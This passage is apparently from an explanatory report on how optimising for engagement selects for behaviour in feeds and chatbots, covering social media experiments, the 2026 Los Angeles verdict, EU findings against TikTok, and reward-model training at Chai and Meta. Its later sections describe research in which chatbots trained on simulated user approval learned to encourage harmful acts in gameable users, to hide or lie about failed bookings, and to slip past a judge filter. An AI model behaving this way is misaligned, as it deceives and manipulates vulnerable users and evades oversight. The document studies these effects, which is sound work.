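The researchers expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test rankings for retention, and that people should return to something that makes them feel good. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The prediction about emotions was the only one of the five main hypotheses that the data did not support. Its failure shows that working out a system's effects from what its selection process ought to favour is unreliable.

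Milli and colleagues also examined whether people want angry tweets but lack a way to ask for them. They built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and they made readers happier, so deliberate choice can't fully explain the anger in the ranked timeline. However, hostility fell mainly because people chose fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers felt no differently about either side than they did after the ranked tweets. The comparison was also exploratory, and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of the tweets in the pool.

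The audit gives good evidence that the ranking causes people to see angrier tweets, but it doesn't show that anger raised those tweets' scores. The ranked tweets may have differed from the recent ones in many other ways, such as topic or popularity. To separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite an angry tweet to make the same point calmly and see whether its predicted engagement falls. They would need a further experiment to test whether users' lower opinion of political opponents was selected for, because it was only if people who think worse of their opponents go on to use Twitter more. Milli and colleagues asked how each tweet made users feel, but did not track what users did afterwards.

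The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so both timelines may reflect some of the ranking's influence.

### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the default feed ranking with reverse-chronological order for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

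The experiment changed only the order of the feed, so this drop measures how much use the ranking adds. The time people still spent on a chronological feed came from other things, such as their friends' posts or the habit of checking a phone. The chronological feed is the baseline here, like the untuned chatbot in the earlier example of lost sleep.

On Facebook, people with chronological feeds saw less material that the researchers classified as uncivil or as containing slurs, which fits the Twitter results. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The default ranking had been filtering out some of that content, so a feed ranked for engagement does not necessarily promote every kind of objectionable post.

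The researchers also measured *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own political side and about the other, over a period of up to three months. They found no significant effect, so the experiment gives no evidence of an effect on this measure that selection could explain. Facebook may still have had an incentive to polarise its users because, as discussed earlier, a system can fail to pursue an incentive.

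Milli and colleagues point out a limit of this design. If ranked feeds reward angry posts, people may learn to write angrier ones, and users with chronological feeds will read those too. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect an effect that reaches everyone through what other people post. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a later experiment that did find an effect on attitudes. Researchers altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X, without the company's cooperation, and found that ranking directly affects political hostility. This result does not overturn the earlier one, because it comes from a different platform and period. Together, the two results make it hard to give a single answer about how "the algorithm" affects polarisation.

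### Why longer sessions can mean two things

In both experiments, researchers needed something besides usage data, such as survey answers, to tell whether the extra time was good for anyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to explain why usage data isn't enough. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping somebody would take them away.

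In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two parts of her mind compete for control. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. The other considers whether the session is worth her time. Four quantities describe what happens:

- p, the *moreishness* of the content, is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive side, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.
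- q is the chance, after each item, that her considered side still has something to gain from continuing.
- v is the average value of an item to her considered side until it has had enough. Items after that point are worth nothing.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time an item takes.

A session has two phases. She first looks at an average of 1/(1 − q) items while she is still interested, and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when her impulsive side lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. So if she visits at all,

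expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She stays away if the net value would be negative. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
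| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

If a company tests the next two feeds against the original, average sessions will grow from five items to nine in both cases, even though one change nearly doubles what the user gets from the feed and the other takes away most of it. Collecting more data on average session length won't distinguish the two changes, because the average is the same for both.

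On the moreish feed, four of the nine items come after the user wants to stop. This is compulsive use as defined for this subject, and it raises the score directly. A company that keeps the feed because sessions are longer has therefore selected for compulsive use. The user's loss of value is a side effect, because it does not lengthen sessions and eventually lowers the score. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off, so she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the point where the user's net value reaches zero. In this model, a company that watches retention would notice nothing wrong until users had almost no reason to visit.

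The company in the model wants its users to be happy and treats what they do as evidence of what they want. This mistake can select for compulsive use without a profit motive or any wish to exploit users, although a company that earns money from viewing time has less reason to look for it. Content that grabs people is not always bad for them. If it is also sufficiently more enjoyable, longer sessions go with happier users up to a point, and with less happy users beyond it.

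Unlike economic models of addictive substances, the model leaves out habit, the effect of past use on how a person responds later. In the model, the user also correctly estimates what a visit will be worth. Real people who overestimate it might keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off, in which case retention would be even less useful for detecting harm.

One way to separate the two kinds of long session is to ask people, as Milli and colleagues did. Another is an experiment based on the model, in which a platform interrupts sessions at random moments with a short pause to give the considered side a chance to decide. If many more people left at the pause than at the same point in uninterrupted sessions, that would be some evidence of compulsive use, though a few would no doubt leave because the pause annoyed them.

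### The Los Angeles verdict

Few people outside the companies can run such experiments, so lawyers and regulators have tried to establish what the companies knew. In 2023, a young Californian called Kaley sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, in what became the first case of this kind decided by a jury. She alleged that using both services from a young age had led to addictive use and contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial.

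The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos and beauty filters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). This was a way around a US law that social media companies have long relied on to protect them from liability for what other people post.

On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and that this had harmed the plaintiff. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors also found the companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to give adequate warning. The jurors were not unanimous. They awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages after finding "malice, oppression or fraud".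 Meta is to pay 70% of the total and YouTube 30%.

The companies disputed that the apps had caused her problems. They questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and pointed to alleged abuse by her parents (FOX 11, *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*). After the verdict, Meta said teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026, and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

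The two main claims before the jury were negligence and failure to warn. Some accounts of the verdict go further. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), for example, reports a conclusion that the apps were "deliberately built to be addictive". A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care to avoid harm that it could have foreseen, so it can be negligent about a by-product, or about a feature that it never tested for engagement. The punitive award required something worse than carelessness, but malice in California law includes consciously disregarding people's safety, which a company can do without gaining anything from the harm itself.

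Whether an effect was selected for could differ from feature to feature. If YouTube kept autoplay because people watched more videos with it, then the extra viewing was selected for. Kleinberg and colleagues show that you can't tell from session lengths how much of that viewing was compulsive. Anyone claiming that lost sleep or depression was also selected for would have to show that being tired or depressed makes teenagers watch more.

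Settlements are even weaker evidence about selection, because they end a case before anyone rules on the facts. The news-agency report *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, published by TechCentral.ie, puts Meta's August 2026 settlement with a majority of US states at nearly $16.7 billion. The states had accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive features and concealing its internal research on harm.

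### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission works under a different legal standard. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them. The Commission can therefore find a breach without deciding why a harmful effect arose or whether the company wanted it.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender as addictive features. Investigators examined the company's risk assessments and internal data, reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. They preliminarily concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and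 how often people open it. They also thought its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*).

TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* cites a Commission spokesman as saying that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13-to-18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. These figures are a reason to investigate, but they can't separate the effect of the recommender from the effect of having a phone in the bedroom.

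On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued further findings about TikTok's recommender, summarised in its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, which the Commission considers harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), the Commission also thinks pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to stated preferences and suggests that it stop using viewing time as a signal.

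TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. Both sets of findings are preliminary, and by late November the Commission had not fined the company. TikTok can still contest the evidence or offer changes. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

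If the Commission's description is right, the feed selects for repetition whenever repeating a subject makes people watch longer, but that doesn't mean it selects for sadness. A user who watches twenty videos about loneliness may feel worse because of what she watched, just as readers in Krueger's simulated news service drifted towards whatever topic an accurate recommender repeated. Her sadness was selected for only if it made her watch more. One could test this by comparing her viewing over the next few days with that of similar users to whom TikTok had shown equally absorbing videos on a cheerful subject.

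Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok's 2025 risk report gives limited information on what users see after a first video, including whether a run of similar videos keeps them on the app for longer. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to break up these runs, but it does not say in the report how much repetition the models allow. To support its rating of the remaining risk, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion is for videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works.

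Studying people who have turned personalisation off would not help much either. EU law requires TikTok to offer a feed without it, but a Commission official said that only 0.2% of users choose that feed. People who seek out such a setting probably use the app differently from everyone else. For a fair comparison, TikTok would have to assign users to the two feeds at random.

### A safety change that TikTok withheld from some users

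TikTok has made at least one comparison of roughly this kind. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal company review that Bloomberg obtained. TikTok had made design changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. One member of this group, Chase Nasca, died by suicide in February 2022 at 16. His feed had been showing him a run of posts about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation from the company in August 2026.

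This kind of document is better evidence about selection than a memo that sets a target for time spent. Such a memo would confirm that a company pursued engagement, which is already clear from how it ranks posts. An email in which an executive worries about teenagers would show that the company foresaw harm, which a court may need to know, but neither the memo nor the email would show whether the harm raised the score.

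A control group can provide better evidence of whether the ranking selected for runs of distressing videos. If users who received the change saw fewer of these runs and also watched less than the control group, the runs had probably been adding to viewing time, and a ranking tuned on viewing time would have selected for them. If viewing time stayed the same, the runs were more likely a by-product of recommending whatever a user had watched before, and TikTok could have removed them with little loss to itself. Companies routinely hold back a change from some users to learn whether it works, so the existence of a control group is not evidence that TikTok was protecting its viewing figures. Better evidence would be a record of what the company measured in the two groups and which result it used to decide when to give everyone else the change.

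## Chai's chatbots, selected for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has published what it measured in each group of such a test. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company picked replies that would keep users talking, and reports live tests of several methods.

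### From users' behaviour to a score

The chatbot was GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). Chai used a version tuned on novels and other literature, because tuning on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland.

The researchers trained their reward model on labels based on users' behaviour, not on people's judgements of the replies. Under the *continuation* label, a reply gets 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. Under the *retry* label, a reply gets 0 if the user pressed the button to get a different reply, and 1 otherwise. A combined label is 1 only when both of the others are 1.

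Suppose a user leaves after the chatbot's fifth reply, having asked for a replacement for the second. With K = 2, the labels are:

| Label | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Irvine and colleagues trained a much smaller language model, GPT-2, as a reward model to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. The app then used best-of-4, in which GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. GPT-J's parameters stayed the same, so users saw only replies that the chatbot could already have produced.

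### The thirty-day test

The researchers then gave four separate groups of new users different versions of the app for thirty days. The first group's version had no reward model, and the other three versions each had one trained on a different label. The table compares those three groups with the first. Retention here means the share of users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Retention |
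|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper gives no absolute figures. If 10% of users without a reward model were still active on day 30, a 30.3% improvement would make that about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over the retry label may be due to chance. The gap between the retry and continuation labels is harder to attribute to chance. All three gains in retention grew over the thirty days, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation.

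### What changing the label rules out

All four groups used the same app and the same underlying chatbot, and only the rule for choosing replies differed. Loneliness, habit and the appeal of a companion available at any hour may explain why people used Chai, but they don't explain why one group had longer conversations than another.

The continuation label lengthened conversations by 20 percentage points more than the retry label did, which is strong evidence that the process selected for longer conversations. A reply scored highly because similar replies had kept earlier users writing, and users who saw the high-scoring replies wrote more. All three reward models also reduced regeneration by about 8%, including the one trained only on continuation, which suggests that some of the added length came from removing garbled replies, as it might with any sensible filter. But if that were the whole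 explanation, the three versions should have lengthened conversations by similar amounts.

In shorter tests, the labels ranked in the same order, but the sizes of their effects differed. With 12 million training examples, training on the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.9%, and training on the retry label lengthened them by 20.6%. Reward models trained on users' star ratings lengthened them by between 1.2% and 9.8%, depending on how many stars counted as a good reply.

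The gain in retention was a by-product of the choice of replies, since no reply earned points for bringing a user back weeks later. But Chai also selected for retention when it chose between versions. It put a reward model through a thirty-day test only if the model had beaten the previous best on conversation length, and Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" in a blog post about this work.

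The test doesn't identify the features of the winning replies. Irvine and colleagues report no editing test, and the reward model may have learned misleading associations. In past conversations, "sleep well" would often have been the last reply because the user had already said goodnight. A reward model trained on whether users continued could learn to score that reply low even though it didn't cause them to leave, and best-of-4 would then favour a candidate that ignored the goodbye. This is one way companion apps might come to resist farewells, which a later section covers.

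Selection for longer conversations may also have favoured romantic messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. A reward model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue could still learn to favour these messages, because a correlation is enough for that prediction.

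### More selection, and slower replies

If choosing replies for continuation lengthens conversations, choosing more strictly should lengthen them further. Irvine and colleagues varied this in several ways:

- **Training data.** They trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples. Each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached 50% with the full set. This estimate allows separately for a change they made along the way to how much of the conversation the reward model could read.
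- **Candidates.** Choosing from eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and choosing from sixteen by 13.6%. The two doublings helped about equally, roughly as the earlier best-of-N arithmetic would predict.
- **Size of the reward model.** Making it ten times larger added about 5 percentage points.

The effect also appeared in another chatbot. When the researchers added the same reward model to Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that others had tuned differently, the gain was about 38 percentage points, compared with 37 for Chai's own version.

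The researchers also deliberately delayed replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.01%, and two seconds by 6.10%. This is a deployment effect, because the delay had nothing to do with which reply the reward model chose. It is similar in size to the effects of selection. Two seconds of delay shortened conversations by nearly as much as doubling the candidates from four to eight lengthened them. A company could therefore lengthen its users' conversations by buying faster computers, and someone who compared average conversation length before and after might attribute the increase to what the chatbot said. Chai used four candidates at the time as a compromise between reply quality, computing cost and delay.

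The paper is a company preprint, and parts of it are unfinished. The gain from setting K to 2 and the margin of error for sixteen candidates still have the placeholder "X" instead of a number, and a note to add an explanation of one result remains in the text. No outside group ran these tests. The main comparison is complete, but the exact sizes of the gains deserve less confidence than their direction and order.

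### Enjoyment or compulsion

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Kleinberg's party host makes the same inference from the empty bowl. The researchers did not measure dependence or sleep, or ask users whether they had wanted to stop. The extra messages could reflect enjoyment, compulsive use or both.

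In the thirty-day results, the continuation label lengthened conversations most and improved retention least. This hints that the label favoured moreish replies, which would produce that pattern in Kleinberg's model. But people also return to things they use compulsively, so the higher retention under the retry label doesn't prove that those users were happier.

The meaning of a retry is also unclear. Chai treats it as a sign of a bad reply, and reports in its blog post that users retried around 20% of replies. MiniMax, which runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, found that its users retry mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to get their own "perfect moment". On that reading, some retries show how much a user cares about the scene, and a reward model trained to avoid them may be learning to favor replies that deliver the emotional peak at the first attempt.

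The measure of conversation length also leaves out the people for whom compulsive use is most plausible. On 25 October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (more than 6,000) had over 500, and 0.1% had over 5,000. These extreme values make the average too unstable to compare between groups, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. As a result, a chatbot that stretched a 90-message conversation to 900 would have lowered its reported average.

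### Companion chatbots since 2023

Chai soon began to train the chatbot itself to keep users talking. According to a timeline on its website, Chai Research used reinforcement learning in May 2023 "to decrease the probability a chat session ends", and moved to best-of-8 that December. It credits training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies with a 20% increase in engagement in March 2024, and a further reinforcement-learning method with another 15% a year later. In November 2025 it said its research on larger models aimed to increase "user revenue and screentime", and the following month it reported 25% more of both. The timeline gives no control groups or margins of error, so it is better evidence of what Chai was selecting for than of how well the selection worked.

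*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an improvement Chai made without any new label, which was to have one of three chatbots, picked at random, write each reply. In thirty-day tests, this mixture kept users engaged for longer than any of the three alone, and longer than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Each chatbot still used a reward model to choose its own replies, but nothing scored the switching between them. Any extra use that came from the switching was therefore selected for only when Chai compared whole versions and kept the mixture.

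Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did so in week-long A/B tests. The largest gain in use per active user was 19.4%. Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes, a signal much like Chai's continuation label, and used it to help choose training examples.

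But Nie and colleagues decided not to use such predictions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups could learn to reward flattery. One reward model's scores also failed to predict how much people would use the twelfth version. It preferred that version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%.

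Most of Meta's tests changed several things at once, so they provide less evidence than Chai's about which effects were selected for. In a smaller, more informative experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so an emoji could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Training did not select for emojis in this run, though the rising count alone could have suggested that it did.

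Meta looked for a user reaction to its general assistant, Meta AI, that correlated with users coming back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares "love" reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and finds that love reactions had the strongest positive correlation with whether people were still active in their second week. Meta then trained a reward model to predict love reactions. Training on such a model selects directly for replies that get love reactions, and for retention only to the extent that the two are correlated.

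The closest successor to Chai's changed-label test is from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health support chatbot called Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of rewarding replies, using simulated users and a second model that predicted whether each user would return. Rewarding only a predicted return raised predicted retention by just 0.78 percentage points, because a return days later is weak evidence of which of several replies is better. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised it by 1.47 points, almost as much as the mixture of 26 signals that the company eventually chose (1.54). Under the agreement reward, though, simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. When long user messages were rewarded, simulated users expressed more distress.

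In a three-week live test with about 6,700 people in each group, a chatbot trained on the chosen mixture raised retention after a week by 2.6 percentage points over the existing chatbot. Its users also expressed more appreciation, agreement and insight. Only one mixture was tested live, so the test can't show which of the rewarded behaviours brought people back. Zhu and colleagues considered the other rewards too risky to try on vulnerable users, so the evidence that those rewards have different effects comes entirely from simulation.

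## Training experiments with simulated approval and with warmth

Researchers can use simulated people to test rewards that would be too risky to try on vulnerable real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a chatbot when simulated users liked its replies, so a harmful reply could raise the score by pleasing someone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained chatbots to sound warmer and then counted their factual errors, which the training did not reward. Harmful behaviour appeared in both experiments, and comparing them helps show how selected behaviour differs from a by-product.

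### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that was already safety-trained. They put it into four kinds of conversation, each with a harmful way to please the user.

| Setting | What happens | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Encouragement to carry on |
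| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not mentioning the error |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | Leading the user to go ahead |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals her views | Agreement |

A separate language model wrote nearly 130,000 opening situations for these conversations, and another played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of replies as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down (ten of each in a batch of 160). They then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and used the updated chatbot in the next round.

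Before training, almost all of the chatbot's replies were unproblematic, apart from some of its advice and a strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for them. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. In follow-up runs of the therapy setting, the measured share of harmful replies to users who rewarded them reached 100% on the most serious subjects. It was lower on subjects such as overeating, partly because the model that counted harmful replies often didn't count encouragement to overeat as harmful.

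In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it carried on as if the error hadn't happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour when they trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Comparing replies from before and after training shows that training caused the change. It doesn't show that the harmful part of a reply raised the rating, because training might also have made the replies friendlier or more confident, and the simulated users might have liked that. Separating these explanations requires users who dislike the harmful part.

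### Finding the 2%

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to keep drinking, so they split the users in that setting into two groups. "Gameable" users rated such encouragement highly, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, like the notes a commercial chatbot might keep from earlier chats. Gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

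Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave appropriately with the vast majority. In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 users are gameable, and encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points but lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging only those 20 users therefore raises the total score by 60 points.

| Whom the chatbot encourages | Change in the total of all ratings |
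|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Everybody | 60 − 2,940 = −2,880 |
| Only the gameable users | +60 |

More generally, suppose encouragement gains g points from a gameable user and loses ℓ points with anyone else. It raises the expected rating from a particular user only if the probability p that she is gameable satisfies

p > ℓ/(g + ℓ).

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the chatbot has to be more than 50% sure that a user is gameable to benefit from targeting her. Only 2% of users are gameable, so it can't be that sure unless her profile makes it clear. In the example, targeting raises ratings by an average of only 0.06 points per user, so a company that watched average ratings would hardly notice it.

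Targeting of this kind is a sign of selection. If the chatbot had picked up a habit of encouraging people for some incidental reason, such as a generally friendlier tone, it would have encouraged the other 98% of users too. Instead, the same model behaved harmfully where this raised its score and appropriately where harmful behaviour would have lowered it.

Another run makes it unlikely that the chatbot treated the two groups differently for reasons other than the ratings, such as having learned from novels to give gullible people bad advice. Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions of character, so the groups differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The chatbot still learned to encourage harm in users who liked red. Ordinary writing gives it no reason to treat people who like red this way, so the connection almost certainly came from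 the ratings. The chatbot also learned faster than with the original profiles, and the researchers suspect that the word "gullible" in those profiles had at first made it more careful. Repeating the run with the colours swapped would be a further check, since the harmful replies should then go to users who like blue.

In a harder version, both groups of users began with identical messages and no profiles, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from their later responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The other users gave lower ratings when it did this. The chatbot had mistaken them for gameable users, so the harm to them was a by-product of behaviour that earned higher ratings from gameable users. Half of the users in these follow-up runs were gameable, and the researchers expect both percentages would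 change if that share were different.

Anyone looking for this signature in a real product should examine the chatbot's replies as well as who is harmed. A chatbot that sends everyone the same midnight messages targets nobody, but it may make an insomniac lose an hour of sleep without harming anyone else. Replies can also differ without any targeting, because people in distress write different messages. A fair test would send the same message with different user profiles, both to the current model and to a copy from before it was trained on user feedback. If only the current model treats the profiles differently, the feedback is a likely cause.

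If no such difference appears, selection is still possible. Nearly everyone dislikes hearing that a booking has failed, so a chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to hide the failure from all of them.

### Safety examples and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of getting the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The safety examples teach the chatbot how to behave in other conversations, but it still scores higher when it encourages a gameable user.

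They did improve the chatbot's results on public tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear whether or not it is true. But those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot did no worse on the tests than the original. This is to be expected when a behaviour appears only with certain users, since a general test is unlikely to include the cues that identify them.

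The other method was to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, however much the user had liked them. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged which conversations were harmful. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one that gave the judge a list of principles and one that had it score harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

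In the therapy and politics settings, the judge filtered out most of the openly harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies consistently, apparently by generalizing from the borderline conversations that remained. The ratings selected for borderline encouragement, and the more extreme replies were largely a by-product, because the judge usually removed them before training could reinforce them. An experiment built to select for harmful behaviour can therefore also produce harmful behaviour it did not select for.

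In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This was harder to detect, and the judge was less likely to veto it. The filter had blocked one way of avoiding the low ratings that follow bad news, but training still rewarded avoiding them.

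The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even in situations written to make that justification difficult. An investigator who saw only this reasoning might see the harm as a well-meant mistake. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

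### How far simulated users resemble people

The researchers instructed the gameable simulated users to like encouragement, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that helped them keep gambling. Williams and colleagues acknowledge other unrealistic features. The booking tool always fails, and simulated users who take up a harmful activity on the chatbot's advice have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

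Simulated users may also be easier to exploit than people. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same model the chatbot was trained from, so the two may have shared biases and blind spots. A real user might become suspicious, ask a friend, or notice that a promised ticket never arrived.

Williams and colleagues reply that their main result requires only a small minority of real users to give feedback of this kind. This is plausible, since people often rate a reply before they find out whether following it will harm them, and some prefer to hear that they are right. Williams and colleagues also cite work by Jiaxin Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on human annotators' feedback taught models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit individually, because a chatbot usually knows nothing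 about the person who will judge its reply.

Given this reply, it is reasonable to expect some selection for pleasing vulnerable users wherever a company trains directly on ratings. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the gain from 2% of real users might be too small or too noisy for training to find. The experiments also covered only one or two exchanges at a time. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The results therefore provide evidence about approval within a conversation, but little about whether training would make a user dependent over several months because dependent users give better ratings.

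In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some were only interviewed, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued an immediate listener who didn't judge them. They also described becoming dependent and hearing only one side of a question, and some kept using the chatbot although they knew the risks. Many had turned to it because they couldn't afford therapy or had nobody else to talk to, which points to a deployment effect. Vecchione and colleagues also blame design that aims at engagement. They did not compare chatbots trained in different ways, so the study can't show how much each cause contributed to the dependence.

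### Warmer replies and more errors

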